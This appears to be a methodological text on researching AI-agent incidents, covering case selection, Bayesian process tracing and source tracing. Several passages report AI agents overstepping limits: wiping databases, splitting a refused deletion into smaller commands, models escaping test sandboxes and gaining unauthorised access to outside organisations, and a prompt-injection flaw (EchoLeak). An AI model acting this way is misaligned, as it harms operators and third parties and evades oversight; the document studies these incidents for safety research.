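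The best negative cases are near misses, in which the outcome almost happened. For example, an agent might ask to wipe a production server and a reviewer might refuse, which is how approval should work. The AI Incident Database's rule on near harm excludes most of these cases, but it does allow a near miss in which the command ran and an unrelated backup saved the data. Such a case is still useful because the team can ask whether a reviewer would have refused the command, just as it would for a real loss.

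To find refusals, the team would need a vendor's approval logs or a company's internal reports. Reviewers will probably notice near misses that would otherwise go unseen, so the team could easily collect many near misses with approval and few without it. These records can show how approval works in particular cases, but the team should not add them to the 420 rows and recalculate the odds ratio.

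Methodologists disagree about how much effort negative cases deserve. The established advice for qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that produce an outcome, is to study negative cases only when they contradict the analysis or closely match a positive case. *Negative Case Selection* argues that studying them is more useful than this advice implies. The approval claim is a good example because it is about preventing harm, and the cases where prevention succeeds are negative cases.

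### The bias towards well-documented incidents

After choosing its incidents, the team may find that most have too little evidence for a case study. A database entry based on two news stories rarely includes what an engineer saw before clicking "approve". The incidents with good evidence are mostly those that led to a lawsuit, an official investigation or a company's public account of what went wrong.

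Fearon and Laitin describe the same temptation in political science. Detailed information is easier to find for rich countries, or for poor ones that happened to attract Western money and attention, so researchers who choose convenient cases end up with unrepresentative ones. Ebbinghaus, in *When less is more*, adds that historical and political processes have already determined which countries are available for comparison. AI incidents are selected twice. The press and the database's editors determine which failures become records, and then courts, regulators and companies determine which records have supporting evidence.

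Lawsuits, official investigations and company reports can all document incidents well, but they tend to cover different kinds of incident. People usually sue over large losses, when they can identify someone to blame and expect that person or company to be able to pay. Investigators concentrate on deaths and on industries that already have an investigating body, which is why automated vehicles have much better records than coding agents. A company may publish a detailed account when doing so makes its response look good or shifts the blame to a supplier. A small firm that lost a week's work and restored it from a backup has little reason to document the incident.

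Studying only incidents with adequate evidence can bias the answer as well as limit the number of cases. Suppose 24 of the 96 losses without approval have adequate evidence, and a reviewer would have prevented 18 of them, or 75%. The proportion is high because the evidence comes from lawsuits, and customers were more willing to sue when the command was obviously dangerous. A reviewer would have prevented only 30 of the other 72 losses, so the true proportion is 48 out of 96, or 50%. The team would get the wrong figure even if it read all 24 documented incidents with perfect accuracy. Without assumptions about the other 72, it could say only that a reviewer would have prevented between 18 and 90 of the 96.

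Documentation can also differ between cells. A company has a strong reason to keep records showing that a user approved a deletion, since those records may protect it in court. Losses with approval could then have excellent logs while losses without approval have none, and the team might mistake that difference in record-keeping for a difference in how the incidents unfolded.

### A procedure for the safety team

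The team can make this bias visible by choosing incidents before it knows how good their evidence is, but it can't remove the bias. The following procedure combines the rules above.

1. Remove failures in which data loss was impossible, using a written rule, and set aside any incident that suggested the claim.
2. Sort the remaining failures into the four cells, and repeat the sorting under any other defensible coding. Begin with incidents that stay in the same cell, and keep a list of those that move.
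3. Decide how many incidents to study in each cell. With a dozen in total, five losses without approval, three losses with approval and two harmless failures from each group would be reasonable.
4. Put the incidents in each cell in random order, taking no more than one from the same faulty release, because a second would mostly repeat the first.
5. Write down the minimum evidence that a case study needs, such as the text of the command and the approval settings at the time.
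6. Work down each list until the cell has enough incidents. Whenever one lacks the minimum evidence, record its ID, its cell, where the team looked and what was missing, then move on to the next.
7. If the evidence shows that the database coded an incident wrongly, move it to the correct cell and record the change. Don't drop it.

The team should set the order in the fourth step before anyone searches for evidence, and ideally publish it. Otherwise a researcher could skip an inconvenient incident and later say that it was poorly documented. Looking for evidence in every incident first and then choosing among the well-documented ones would be quicker, but it would hide how many incidents had no evidence.

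When the team reports its results, it should use the database's records to compare the incidents it dropped with the ones it studied. Suppose it went through 20 losses without approval to find five with enough evidence. If four of those five had led to lawsuits, but only one of the 15 it dropped had, its findings would mainly concern losses that people sued over. It could then look for a few more incidents without lawsuits, perhaps by asking the affected companies directly, or limit its claim to the kind of loss it was able to study.

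## Writing the within-case tests before reading the evidence

After drawing its dozen incidents and before opening any logs, the safety team should write down what each piece of evidence would prove. People who already know what a log contains tend to think they could have predicted it, and they score the evidence as if they had.

In one of the 96 recorded losses without an approval step, an agent deleted a company's customer database. The team's explanation, H1, is that an approval step would have stopped the loss. The rival explanation, H2, is that the operator (the employee running the agent) would have approved the command anyway. Nobody can observe what the operator would have done, so the team has to look for traces that are more likely under one explanation than the other.

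### The four tests

Process tracers usually distinguish four types of test, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out in 1997. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable. If H1 is right, the logs should show that the command ran without any request to the operator. If they show a request that the operator granted, that rules out H1 and gives H2 some support. Passing the test weakens H2 somewhat but doesn't confirm H1, because a command can also run unreviewed at a company whose operator would have approved anything.

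Passing a smoking-gun test is enough to confirm an explanation. Suppose the agent had asked to run the same command a month earlier, while approval was on, and the operator had refused. In Collier's scheme, that would confirm H1 and substantially weaken H2. Finding no such refusal would weaken H1 only somewhat, since a careful operator may never have faced such a request.

Passing a doubly decisive test confirms an explanation and eliminates its rivals, while failing it eliminates the explanation. A surprise drill would come close if, shortly before the loss, the company had slipped the same command in among routine requests to see whether the operator refused it. A drill held after the loss would be much weaker evidence, because an operator who has just lost a database will be on guard.

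A straw-in-the-wind test can neither confirm nor eliminate an explanation. If the operator had recently taken a safety course, H1 would become slightly more credible and H2 slightly less. If not, the reverse would be true.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, since the same evidence may count as a different kind of test for a researcher with different background knowledge. In a 2019 addendum, he recommends using the categories alongside newer Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of a test as a matter of degree.

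### Turning the tests into odds

The Bayesian version replaces the four categories with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under H1 divided by its probability under H2. The rule for updating is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The ratio uses the probabilities of finding the trace if the team finds it, and the probabilities of not finding it if the team looks properly and doesn't find it. Each test in the table starts with H1 at a probability of 0.50.

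| Test | Trace | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | H1 after passing | H1 after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Operator had recently taken a safety course | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Hoop | Logs show the command ran without a request | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | Operator had refused the same command earlier | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Doubly decisive | Operator refused the command in a surprise drill before the loss | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

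The probability of passing the hoop test is 0.98 under H1, rather than 1, because logs can be wrong. It is 0.49 under H2 because an operator who approves everything may well have approved this command too, in which case the database wrongly lists the incident as having no approval step.

Passing the hoop test doubles the odds on H1, since 0.98 / 0.49 is 2. Passing the smoking-gun test multiplies them by 10. If H1 passes both, even odds become 20 to 1, a probability of 20/21, or 0.95.

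| Hoop test | Smoking-gun test | Odds on H1 | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Passed | Failed | 1.25 to 1 | 0.56 |
| Failed | Passed | 0.39 to 1 | 0.28 |
| Failed | Failed | 0.02 to 1 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the logs show that the operator granted the request, but the operator had earlier refused the same command. H1 still has a probability of 0.28 only because that combination is strange enough to suggest that the log is wrong. The team should check the log before calculating further.

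The result also depends on the starting odds. Even odds fit the earlier calculation that approval would have prevented 48 of the 96 losses if the whole gap were causal, but that calculation assumes the claim the team is testing. A sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 4 would end at 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, after H1 passed both tests.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains why tests of the same kind can differ so much in strength. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women in the Indian state of Kerala had high status. If so, women there should have had fairly high rates of literacy and survival. Such rates were unusual in India, so passing this hoop test gave the argument real support. Mahoney also discusses the idea that people in Kerala ate too little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have proved it, and was common elsewhere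 in India. Its comparative rarity in Kerala was therefore strong evidence against the idea, even though the idea had only failed a smoking-gun test.

The same holds for the approval example. If the command had only a 0.10 chance of running without a request under H2, passing the hoop test would multiply the odds on H1 by 9.8 instead of 2. If the chance of an earlier refusal were 0.90 under H1 and 0.09 under H2, finding a refusal would still multiply the odds by 10, but finding none would lower the probability of H1 from 0.50 to 0.10 instead of 0.38.

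"Failed" can also cover outcomes that affect the probability of H1 differently. The operator may never have received such a request, or may have received one and approved it. Suppose the probability of no request is 0.55 under both explanations, while the probability of an approval is 0.05 under H1 and 0.41 under H2. H1 has a probability of 0.67 after passing the hoop test. It stays at 0.67 if the team learns that nobody had ever asked, and falls to 0.20 if the team learns that the operator had approved the same command. The figure of 0.56 in the table is right only for someone who knows that there was no refusal but doesn't know why. The team should therefore list every possible outcome of a test separately.

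### Choosing rivals and describing the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, give step-by-step guidelines for this kind of scoring. They advise comparing an explanation with specific rivals, because "H1 is false" could mean too many things for anyone to judge how probable the evidence would be if it were. In their example, a murder suspect's glove at the crime scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the alternative culprit is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if it is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted the glove.

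The approval example shows how much omitting a rival explanation can change the result. A third explanation, H3, is that the operator would have refused the command, but the agent would then have destroyed the data in some other way, perhaps through a series of harmless-looking steps. The logs and the earlier refusal are just as probable under H3 as under H1. If all three explanations start out equally likely and both traces are found, H1 and H3 each end at 0.49 and H2 at 0.02. The same evidence raised H1 to 0.95 when H2 was its only rival. To separate H1 from H3, the team would need a different trace, such as what the agent did after earlier refusals.

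Fairfield and Charman also recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular source made a statement. Here, the evidence is that the operator told an investigator "I would have refused" after a costly loss. If the probability of that statement is 0.90 under H1 and 0.70 under H2, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. A team that recorded the evidence as "the operator would have refused" would be assuming what it meant to test.

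The team must judge each piece of evidence given the evidence it has already used. Suppose the logs show that the command ran without an approval request, and the team then finds a settings file showing that approval was off. After the logs, such a file is almost certain under either explanation, so it adds almost nothing. Counting it as a separate hoop test would wrongly double the odds to 40 to 1.

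Fairfield and Charman express the weight of evidence in decibels, which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Ratios of 2, 10 and 20 are about 3, 10 and 13 decibels. They suggest about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence, and they object that a textbook example of a smoking gun was worth only 6 decibels. By that standard, the earlier refusal is useful evidence but not a smoking gun. They regard the four categories as unnecessary once a researcher judges likelihood ratios directly, but the categories are still useful for planning because they help the team remember to ask what failing a test would mean.

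### How the record came about

The tests so far trace only how the harm came about, so they can't detect a pattern that selective reporting has created. The team also needs to trace how each incident got into the database.

Suppose the team investigates all 96 losses without approval and establishes that an approval step would have stopped every one. The gap between 40% and 20% could still come entirely from recording. In the population imagined earlier, each group had 160 losses, but the database recorded far more of those without approval. The groups could have equal losses even if approval is effective, provided companies require it mainly for their most dangerous work. Reviewers would prevent many losses there, but enough would remain to match the other group.

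IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, part of a toolkit for evaluating development projects, states that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention".

For each incident, the team can set up a second pair of rival explanations. R1 is that the loss entered the database because nobody had approved the command, and would have stayed private if somebody had. R2 is that the loss would have entered the database either way. To test them, the team can use Mahoney's account of how historians establish that an unobserved event took place. Historians ask what traces the event must have left, and what traces could exist only if it had happened.

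If R1 is right, the missing approval must have been part of the story from the start, so the team should find the earliest public account, which may be a social media post that predates every article in the database. Finding that a company had kept quiet about a similar loss that one of its operators had approved would be a smoking gun for R1. Finding a legal or contractual duty to announce every loss publicly, whatever the cause, would be one for R2. The probabilities below are again invented, and each row starts from even odds.

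| Trace | Probability under R1 | Probability under R2 | R1 if found | R1 if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest public account mentions that nobody approved the command | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Company kept quiet about a similar loss that an operator had approved | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Company had to announce the loss publicly whatever its cause | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

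Evidence about how the incident came to be reported will mostly come from different sources than evidence about the harm. The team can ask the reporter how they learned of the story, check whether an editor found it while searching the local press, and compare the company's support tickets with its public notices. The team should also ask who first described the loss as an AI failure.

The team should also trace how the recorded losses with approval became public. Selective recording is a difference between groups, so running these tests only on losses without approval would not be enough. If losses without approval mostly became public through posts about runaway agents and losses with approval mostly through court filings, the two groups were selected in different ways. To study losses that were never recorded, the team would need to start from a private list, such as a vendor's support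 tickets, and ask why some became public and others didn't.

Tracing may also identify a route into the database that is equally likely to record losses from either group. Suppose companies must publish a notice of any outage longer than an hour, and the database picks up these notices whether or not anyone approved the command. If 15% of losses in each group of the imagined population have a notice, that covers 24 of the 96 recorded losses without approval and 24 of the 36 with it. Each group has 144 recorded harmless failures, so counting only losses with a notice reduces the odds ratio from 2.67 to 1. The team should include every loss that had a notice, even if a post appeared first, because excluding those with earlier posts would remove more losses from the group that attracts posts.

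### The dispute over scoring

H1 and H2 do not themselves imply that the chance of an earlier refusal is 0.40 under one and 0.04 under the other. A vendor's approval logs might provide real frequencies, but usually the numbers are judgements. Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They recommend trying different values, and see explicit scores mainly as a way to locate disagreements and train intuition.

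Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examined the claim that Bayesian process tracing prevents confirmation bias, among others, and concluded that the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects. In a reply, *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) assessed the method much more positively and aimed to clarify, among other points, what it means for hypotheses to be mutually exclusive. Explanations can share causes and still exclude each other, as H1 and H3 do. Under both, the operator would have refused, but the refusal would have saved the data only under H1.

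The disagreement is partly about how much evidence anyone proposes to score. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, knew of nobody who had advocated writing up a formal analysis of every piece of evidence in a case study, and expected most researchers to use the logic informally or score only one or a few pieces. Bennett also thought the best way to estimate likelihood ratios was still an open question. Bennett and two colleagues had sought a grant to test whether groups estimate them better than individuals do, but did not get it. In the same symposium, Alan Jacobs welcomed explicit scores because they expose a researcher's premises to criticism. But the scores still come from informal reasoning, and Jacobs would prefer to derive them from a written causal model so that readers can criticise that reasoning too.

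Another response is to count evidence instead of scoring it. López and Bowers (2025), in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, calculate a p-value, the probability of finding evidence at least as favourable to H1 as what was found if the rival explanation is right. They imagine an urn containing all the evidence a researcher might have found. If two interviews both support H1, the urn contains those two items and three unseen items that don't, giving the rival a majority of one. A researcher drawing two items at random would get both supporting interviews one time in ten, so p is at most 0.10. A larger majority for the rival would make p smaller, which is why López and Bowers call their choice conservative.

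With three supporting items and no others, the same formula gives 1/35, or about 0.03, which is already below the usual threshold of 0.05. Unless the researcher weights the items, the result is the same whether they are three safety courses or three earlier refusals. The p-value also isn't the probability that the rival explanation is right.

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, apply counting to the Bayesian approach. A Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio for the whole body of evidence. In their example, a researcher has twelve observations, nine of which favour H1, including one secret memo. If the researcher assigns likelihood ratios of 5 to 1 to ordinary observations and 50 to 1 to the memo, the Bayes factor is 156,250. A colleague who assigns 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1 instead gets about 15. The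 two agree on which hypothesis each observation favours, but their results differ by a factor of about 10,000.

López and colleagues use only the counts. They take H1 to mean that more than half of all the evidence the researcher could have found favours H1, and the rival to mean that at most half does. For H1, they average the probability of the observed count over every share above one half. For the rival, they make two calculations. One averages over every share up to one half, and the other uses exactly one half, the value most favourable to the rival when most observations support H1. With k of N observations favouring H1, and S the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N+1, j) for j from 0 to k, the results are:

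uniform-weights Bayes factor = S / (2^(N+1) − S)

worst-case Bayes factor = S / ((N+1) × C(N, k))

For nine out of twelve, these are 20.67 and 2.73. López and colleagues set the rival aside if the first is at least 20 and the second is above 1.

They tried this on six published studies. Two AI agents coded the evidence in each, one sympathetic to the author's explanation and one sceptical, and only observations both agents agreed on counted. The researchers then checked the coding by hand. Five studies passed both thresholds on counts alone. The sixth, on a reform of social benefits in Norway, had seven observations in favour and four against, which gave Bayes factors of 4.16 and 0.83. It passed only when the researchers counted its smoking gun, a letter giving the threat of legal action as the reason for the change, as several ordinary observations, and counting it as five was enough.

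Some of the passes were fragile. In a study of land reform in Scandinavia, also nine to three, the conclusion would change if the search had been 1% more likely to find a supporting observation than an opposing one. In a study of Wikipedia, with all twelve observations in favour, the conclusion would hold even if the search had been more than five times as likely to find supporting ones. Dependence between observations also weakens the evidence. In the nine-to-three example, a correlation of only 0.02 lowers the first Bayes factor from 20.67 to 13.78. The six results are also weak evidence that the method works, because the coders could use only the evidence that each author had chosen to publish.

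Counting observations works poorly for AI incidents. After a serious loss, the vendor and the customer write most of the documents, and both may have reasons to favour the same explanation. Most of the available evidence could then support H2 even though one log entry proves H1. In the approval example, where two observations both favour H1, the two Bayes factors are 7 and 2.33, which isn't enough to set H2 aside. Four observations that all favoured H1 would be enough, however weak they were.

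The team would do better to score a few important traces and show how the result changes with a critic's numbers. If the critic halves the weight of both tests in decibels, the odds fall from 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, and the probability of H1 falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Counts and estimates of search bias are still a useful check when a case study relies on many small clues.

### Registering the tests

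The team registers its tests by depositing a dated copy of the plan somewhere the team can't alter it later. The plan should contain the rival explanations, the exact trace for each test, where the team will look, every outcome it can foresee, and the probabilities. Two people should set the probabilities separately and keep both sets, since averaging them would hide disagreement that readers need to see.

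Registration matters because researchers choose the probabilities themselves, and one who has already read about the earlier refusal may decide that its chance under H2 was 0.01 rather than 0.04. That small change raises the final odds from 20:1 to 80:1, and without registration a reader could not tell when the researcher made it.

The plan should also distinguish a failed test from one the team couldn't run. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, their absence shouldn't change the odds on H1. If it normally keeps them for a year and only this incident's logs are missing, the gap may be evidence, and the team should decide in advance how to score it. The plan should exclude any trace that merely repeats the article behind the database entry.

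Investigators will still find things they didn't expect. In the third incident, the team might discover that an agent had evaded an earlier refusal by splitting a deletion into smaller commands, which would support H3. The team should report the discovery and note that it chose the score after seeing the evidence. It can then add a test for this kind of trace to the registered tests, with a new date, before opening the evidence for the fourth incident.

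## Gathering case evidence that does not repeat the database record

The safety team's plan rules out any trace that merely repeats the article behind the database entry. Nested analysis depends on this rule because Lieberman uses case studies to judge whether a statistical relationship is plausible, and they can do so only if they add information that the cross-case test did not use. *When Multi-Method Research Subverts Methodological Pluralism* quotes a textbook's version of this condition, that agreement between methods deserves extra confidence if their weaknesses really differ. Studies of countries often meet it, because official statistics and interviews with former ministers tend to go wrong in different ways. In incident research, the database entry and the trace can both come from the same news story.

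### One story behind the record and the case study

Suppose a founder posts that a coding agent wiped the company's customer database before anyone could stop it. A reporter writes an article based on the post, and an editor creates an incident record from the article. A language model reads the record and enters "no approval step", so the incident is counted among the 96 losses without approval. Months later, the team draws this incident for a case study, finds the article and writes a narrative in which the agent acted without approval.

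The case study's agreement with the database is no evidence about whether approval was on. If the founder had clicked "approve" and was too embarrassed to admit it, the post, the article, the record and the narrative would still agree, and all four would be wrong.

Reading more of the reports attached to the record may not reveal what caused an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that news-based databases lack the logs and system details needed to identify causes. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between unavailable facts, which a database's editors lack because someone else holds them, and unattainable facts, which nobody can recover. A case study can add only the unavailable facts.

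The original article may still contain evidence that the cross-case test did not use. For example, it might quote an engineer who refused a similar command a month earlier, a fact the dataset has no column for. The quotation is new, but it depends on the same reporter as the rest of the article, so the team needs to track individual statements as well as documents.

### How much a second report adds

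The rule for combining two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, under an explanation H is:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)

The last term is the probability of the second piece of evidence given the first. Suppose two articles each report that the company's operators routinely refused risky commands. Each report has a probability of 0.80 if an approval step would have stopped the loss (H1) and 0.20 if the operator would have approved the command anyway (H2), so each has a likelihood ratio of 4.

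If the two reporters worked independently, their articles raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the second reporter copied the first, the second article was certain to agree with the first under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

The team often won't know whether the second reporter checked anything, but it can estimate the chance that the reporter copied and use that estimate to work out the result.

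| Chance that the second report is a copy | P(E₂ given E₁) under H1 | P(E₂ given E₁) under H2 | Combined odds on H1 | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 11.7 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying lowers the combined odds by a quarter. The error grows quickly with more articles. Five independent reports of this strength would give odds of 1,024 to 1, above the level Fairfield and Charman suggest for decisive evidence. If four of the five are rewrites of the fifth, the correct odds are still 4 to 1.

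The order in which reports appear does not reliably show whether one depends on another. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who tells a researcher in December a story that a newspaper printed in May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it. A researcher who does the interview first and then finds the article should not treat the article as full confirmation. An engineer interviewed a year after a loss may also sincerely repeat what the press wrote about it. The team should ask what the engineer saw at the time and what they read about it later.

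Fairfield and Charman also argue that how much two sources depend on each other can vary with the explanation under consideration, so they reject classing sources as simply independent or not. Suppose the vendor and the customer both state that the customer had switched approval off. If that is true, each could know it from its own records, and the statements are nearly independent. If a bug in the product had skipped the approval prompt instead, the statements are closely connected, because the customer would have little reason to agree with the vendor unless the two had settled on a common account.

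Nobody can work out every such connection, so Fairfield and Charman advise treating similar information from similar sources as a single piece of evidence. The team can also check its work by scoring the evidence again in a different order. The final odds should be the same, so if they differ, the team has misjudged how the pieces of evidence depend on each other.

### Tracing a statement to its origin

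Incident databases preserve some of the trail of sources behind a record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database to base a record on a primary public document where possible and to avoid articles that rewrite earlier coverage without adding reporting. But when sources are of similar quality, editors choose the earliest one without a paywall, so the record may not include the article that broke the story.

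If the annotators left notes, a researcher can also see which passage the coded cause depends on. Paeth and colleagues describe how annotators using the database's taxonomy of technical causes save the text behind each label, record their reasoning, and mark the label as "known" or "potential".

The team can trace its evidence as follows:

1. Break the case narrative into single statements, such as "approval was off when the command ran".
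2. For each statement, ask who could have observed the fact. The account's administrator and the vendor can see an approval setting, but a reporter normally can't.
3. Follow links, quotations and phrases such as "according to" back to someone who observed the fact, or until the trail ends. Identical quotations and shared mistakes in names or figures suggest copying.
4. Give each origin a label and write it beside every statement that depends on it.
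5. Mark the origins that the database record and its coded cause already use.
6. Score each origin only once for any given fact. Don't use a marked origin to confirm the database's coding.
7. If the trail ends without an origin, calculate the result twice, treating the statement first as a copy and then as independent.

Suppose the founder's incident has six documents.

| Document | What it states or shows about approval | Origin | New evidence about the coding? |
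|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's post | Nobody approved the command | Founder | No |
| News article | Nobody approved the command | Founder | No |
| Two rewrites of the article | Nobody approved the command | Founder | No |
| Vendor's public statement | The customer had switched approval off | Vendor's logs | Yes |
| Log that the customer exported from the vendor's system | The command ran without a request | Vendor's logs | Yes, in place of the vendor's statement |

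If each of six documents had a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that nobody approved the command, a careless researcher would multiply the ratios to get 4,096 to 1. But only the vendor's logs add a source that the database record did not already draw on. The team should score the exported log and drop the vendor's statement about it, because the log is closer to the event.

Atherton and McGregor advise checking whether a source is the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, a regulator, an opponent in court or a journalist. They note that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it said or did while protecting it from blame. Journalists are more independent but may have seen only part of the evidence.

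### Logs and system information

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that sorts the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include unclear requests, misleading information and excessive access. Cognitive errors are failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent thinks like a person. For example, an agent might delete a database because a confusing request led it to mistake a live system for a test copy, and because nothing in the connecting code blocked the deletion.

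To find out which causes operated, an investigator needs three kinds of information. The first is a timestamped activity log of everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its prompts, the material it read, its written reasoning and its actions. The second is system documentation, including the exact model version and a record of recent changes. The third is information about the tools, such as what each one allowed the agent to do and its state before and after the incident.

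For the approval claim, the log can show whether the agent requested permission, what the request contained and how long the operator took to answer. The log is especially useful because software recorded it before anyone knew there would be a dispute. A company's self-interest affects the evidence later, when the company decides which parts of the log to release. The agent's written reasoning needs more caution. Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

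Public accounts rarely contain this much. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a malicious email extract private information from the assistant. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Public notices describe what could happen, but they don't explain why the safeguards missed it. They also don't show whether the model failed to recognise the hidden instructions or recognised them and complied, and these explanations would call for different repairs.

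Users can provide some of the best evidence because they know what access they granted and may still have the settings. In a 2024 incident that Ezell and colleagues cite, a user asked an agent to connect to another computer on the same network, and the agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable. The user posted that they had walked away and forgotten the agent was running, which is more direct evidence about human oversight than most news reports provide.

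Sidhu and colleagues add that an investigator needs organisational records, such as documented safeguards and the company's rules for approvals. These could show, for example, that a company required approval on paper but gave one engineer 400 requests a day. Support tickets also matter because people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

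The main practical problem is that logs may be gone by the time investigators ask for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This protects customers' privacy, but investigators may have to depend on whatever the customer saved. A team that starts from a six-month-old news article will often be too late, so it should ask companies to preserve their logs as soon as it has selected its cases.

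### Crash investigators and courts

The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much an official inquiry can add to a database record. In March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, so someone coding the incident for a database could reasonably record that the system had human oversight. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

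The US National Transportation Safety Board had access to the car's data, video of the operator, and Uber's staff and documents. Its investigators found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and when the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

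The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. For someone studying human approval, these findings are much more useful than a "yes" in the oversight column because they explain why the human check failed.

The board has less reason than the company or the victim's family to favour one account, because it does not decide legal liability. It still relies on companies to help interpret their own systems, and it lets them take part in gathering facts but not in the analysis. The Tempe inquiry took about 20 months. The safety team can use it as a standard for evidence but can't expect to find a similar report for any of its 96 losses.

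Courts can compel evidence that no company would volunteer, including internal messages and sworn testimony, but a case may end before they do. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, so neither case produced a full trial. American law also bars the safety board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages. This keeps the board's work separate from disputes over compensation, but a court may have to establish the cause again.

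A court document's value depends on its type. A complaint sets out one side's allegations, often before that side has seen any internal records, and its lawyers may have taken the facts from the same news story that the database's editor used. Exhibits and cross-examined testimony are much more likely to contain new information. A settlement without an admission proves neither side's account, and in such cases Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged.

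### Company accounts and outside evaluators

Companies have the most detailed evidence about their own systems and the strongest interest in how others interpret it. Anthropic's series of disclosures in 2026 illustrates both points. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic described the account as its current understanding. According to the same post, OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

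Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

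The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts. Because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found this set, which included the fourth incident, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is some reassurance, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, which might share some of its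 blind spots.

Some of the company's statements deserve more trust than others. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so its admission is strong evidence that the access occurred. Its account of the causes needs more scrutiny, because a mistake in a third party's test environment reflects less badly on Anthropic than a flaw in its models, though Anthropic named both. Fairfield and Charman give a related example of a presidential adviser who credits the president's public appeals for the passage of a pension reform. The adviser would have good reason to tell the same story if the president's staff had bribed legislators. The team should ask what a company would have written if the rival explanation were true.

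The four incidents also provide less evidence than four independent ones would, because all of them occurred in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of accidental internet connection. A separate report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, adds more evidence. Anthropic explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, so an accidental connection isn't necessary for this kind of behaviour. The report also came from a different organisation's tests, so the institute could examine the evidence without relying on Anthropic's search.

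Outside evaluators can also check a company's own account. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and to employees, who were permitted to share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension.

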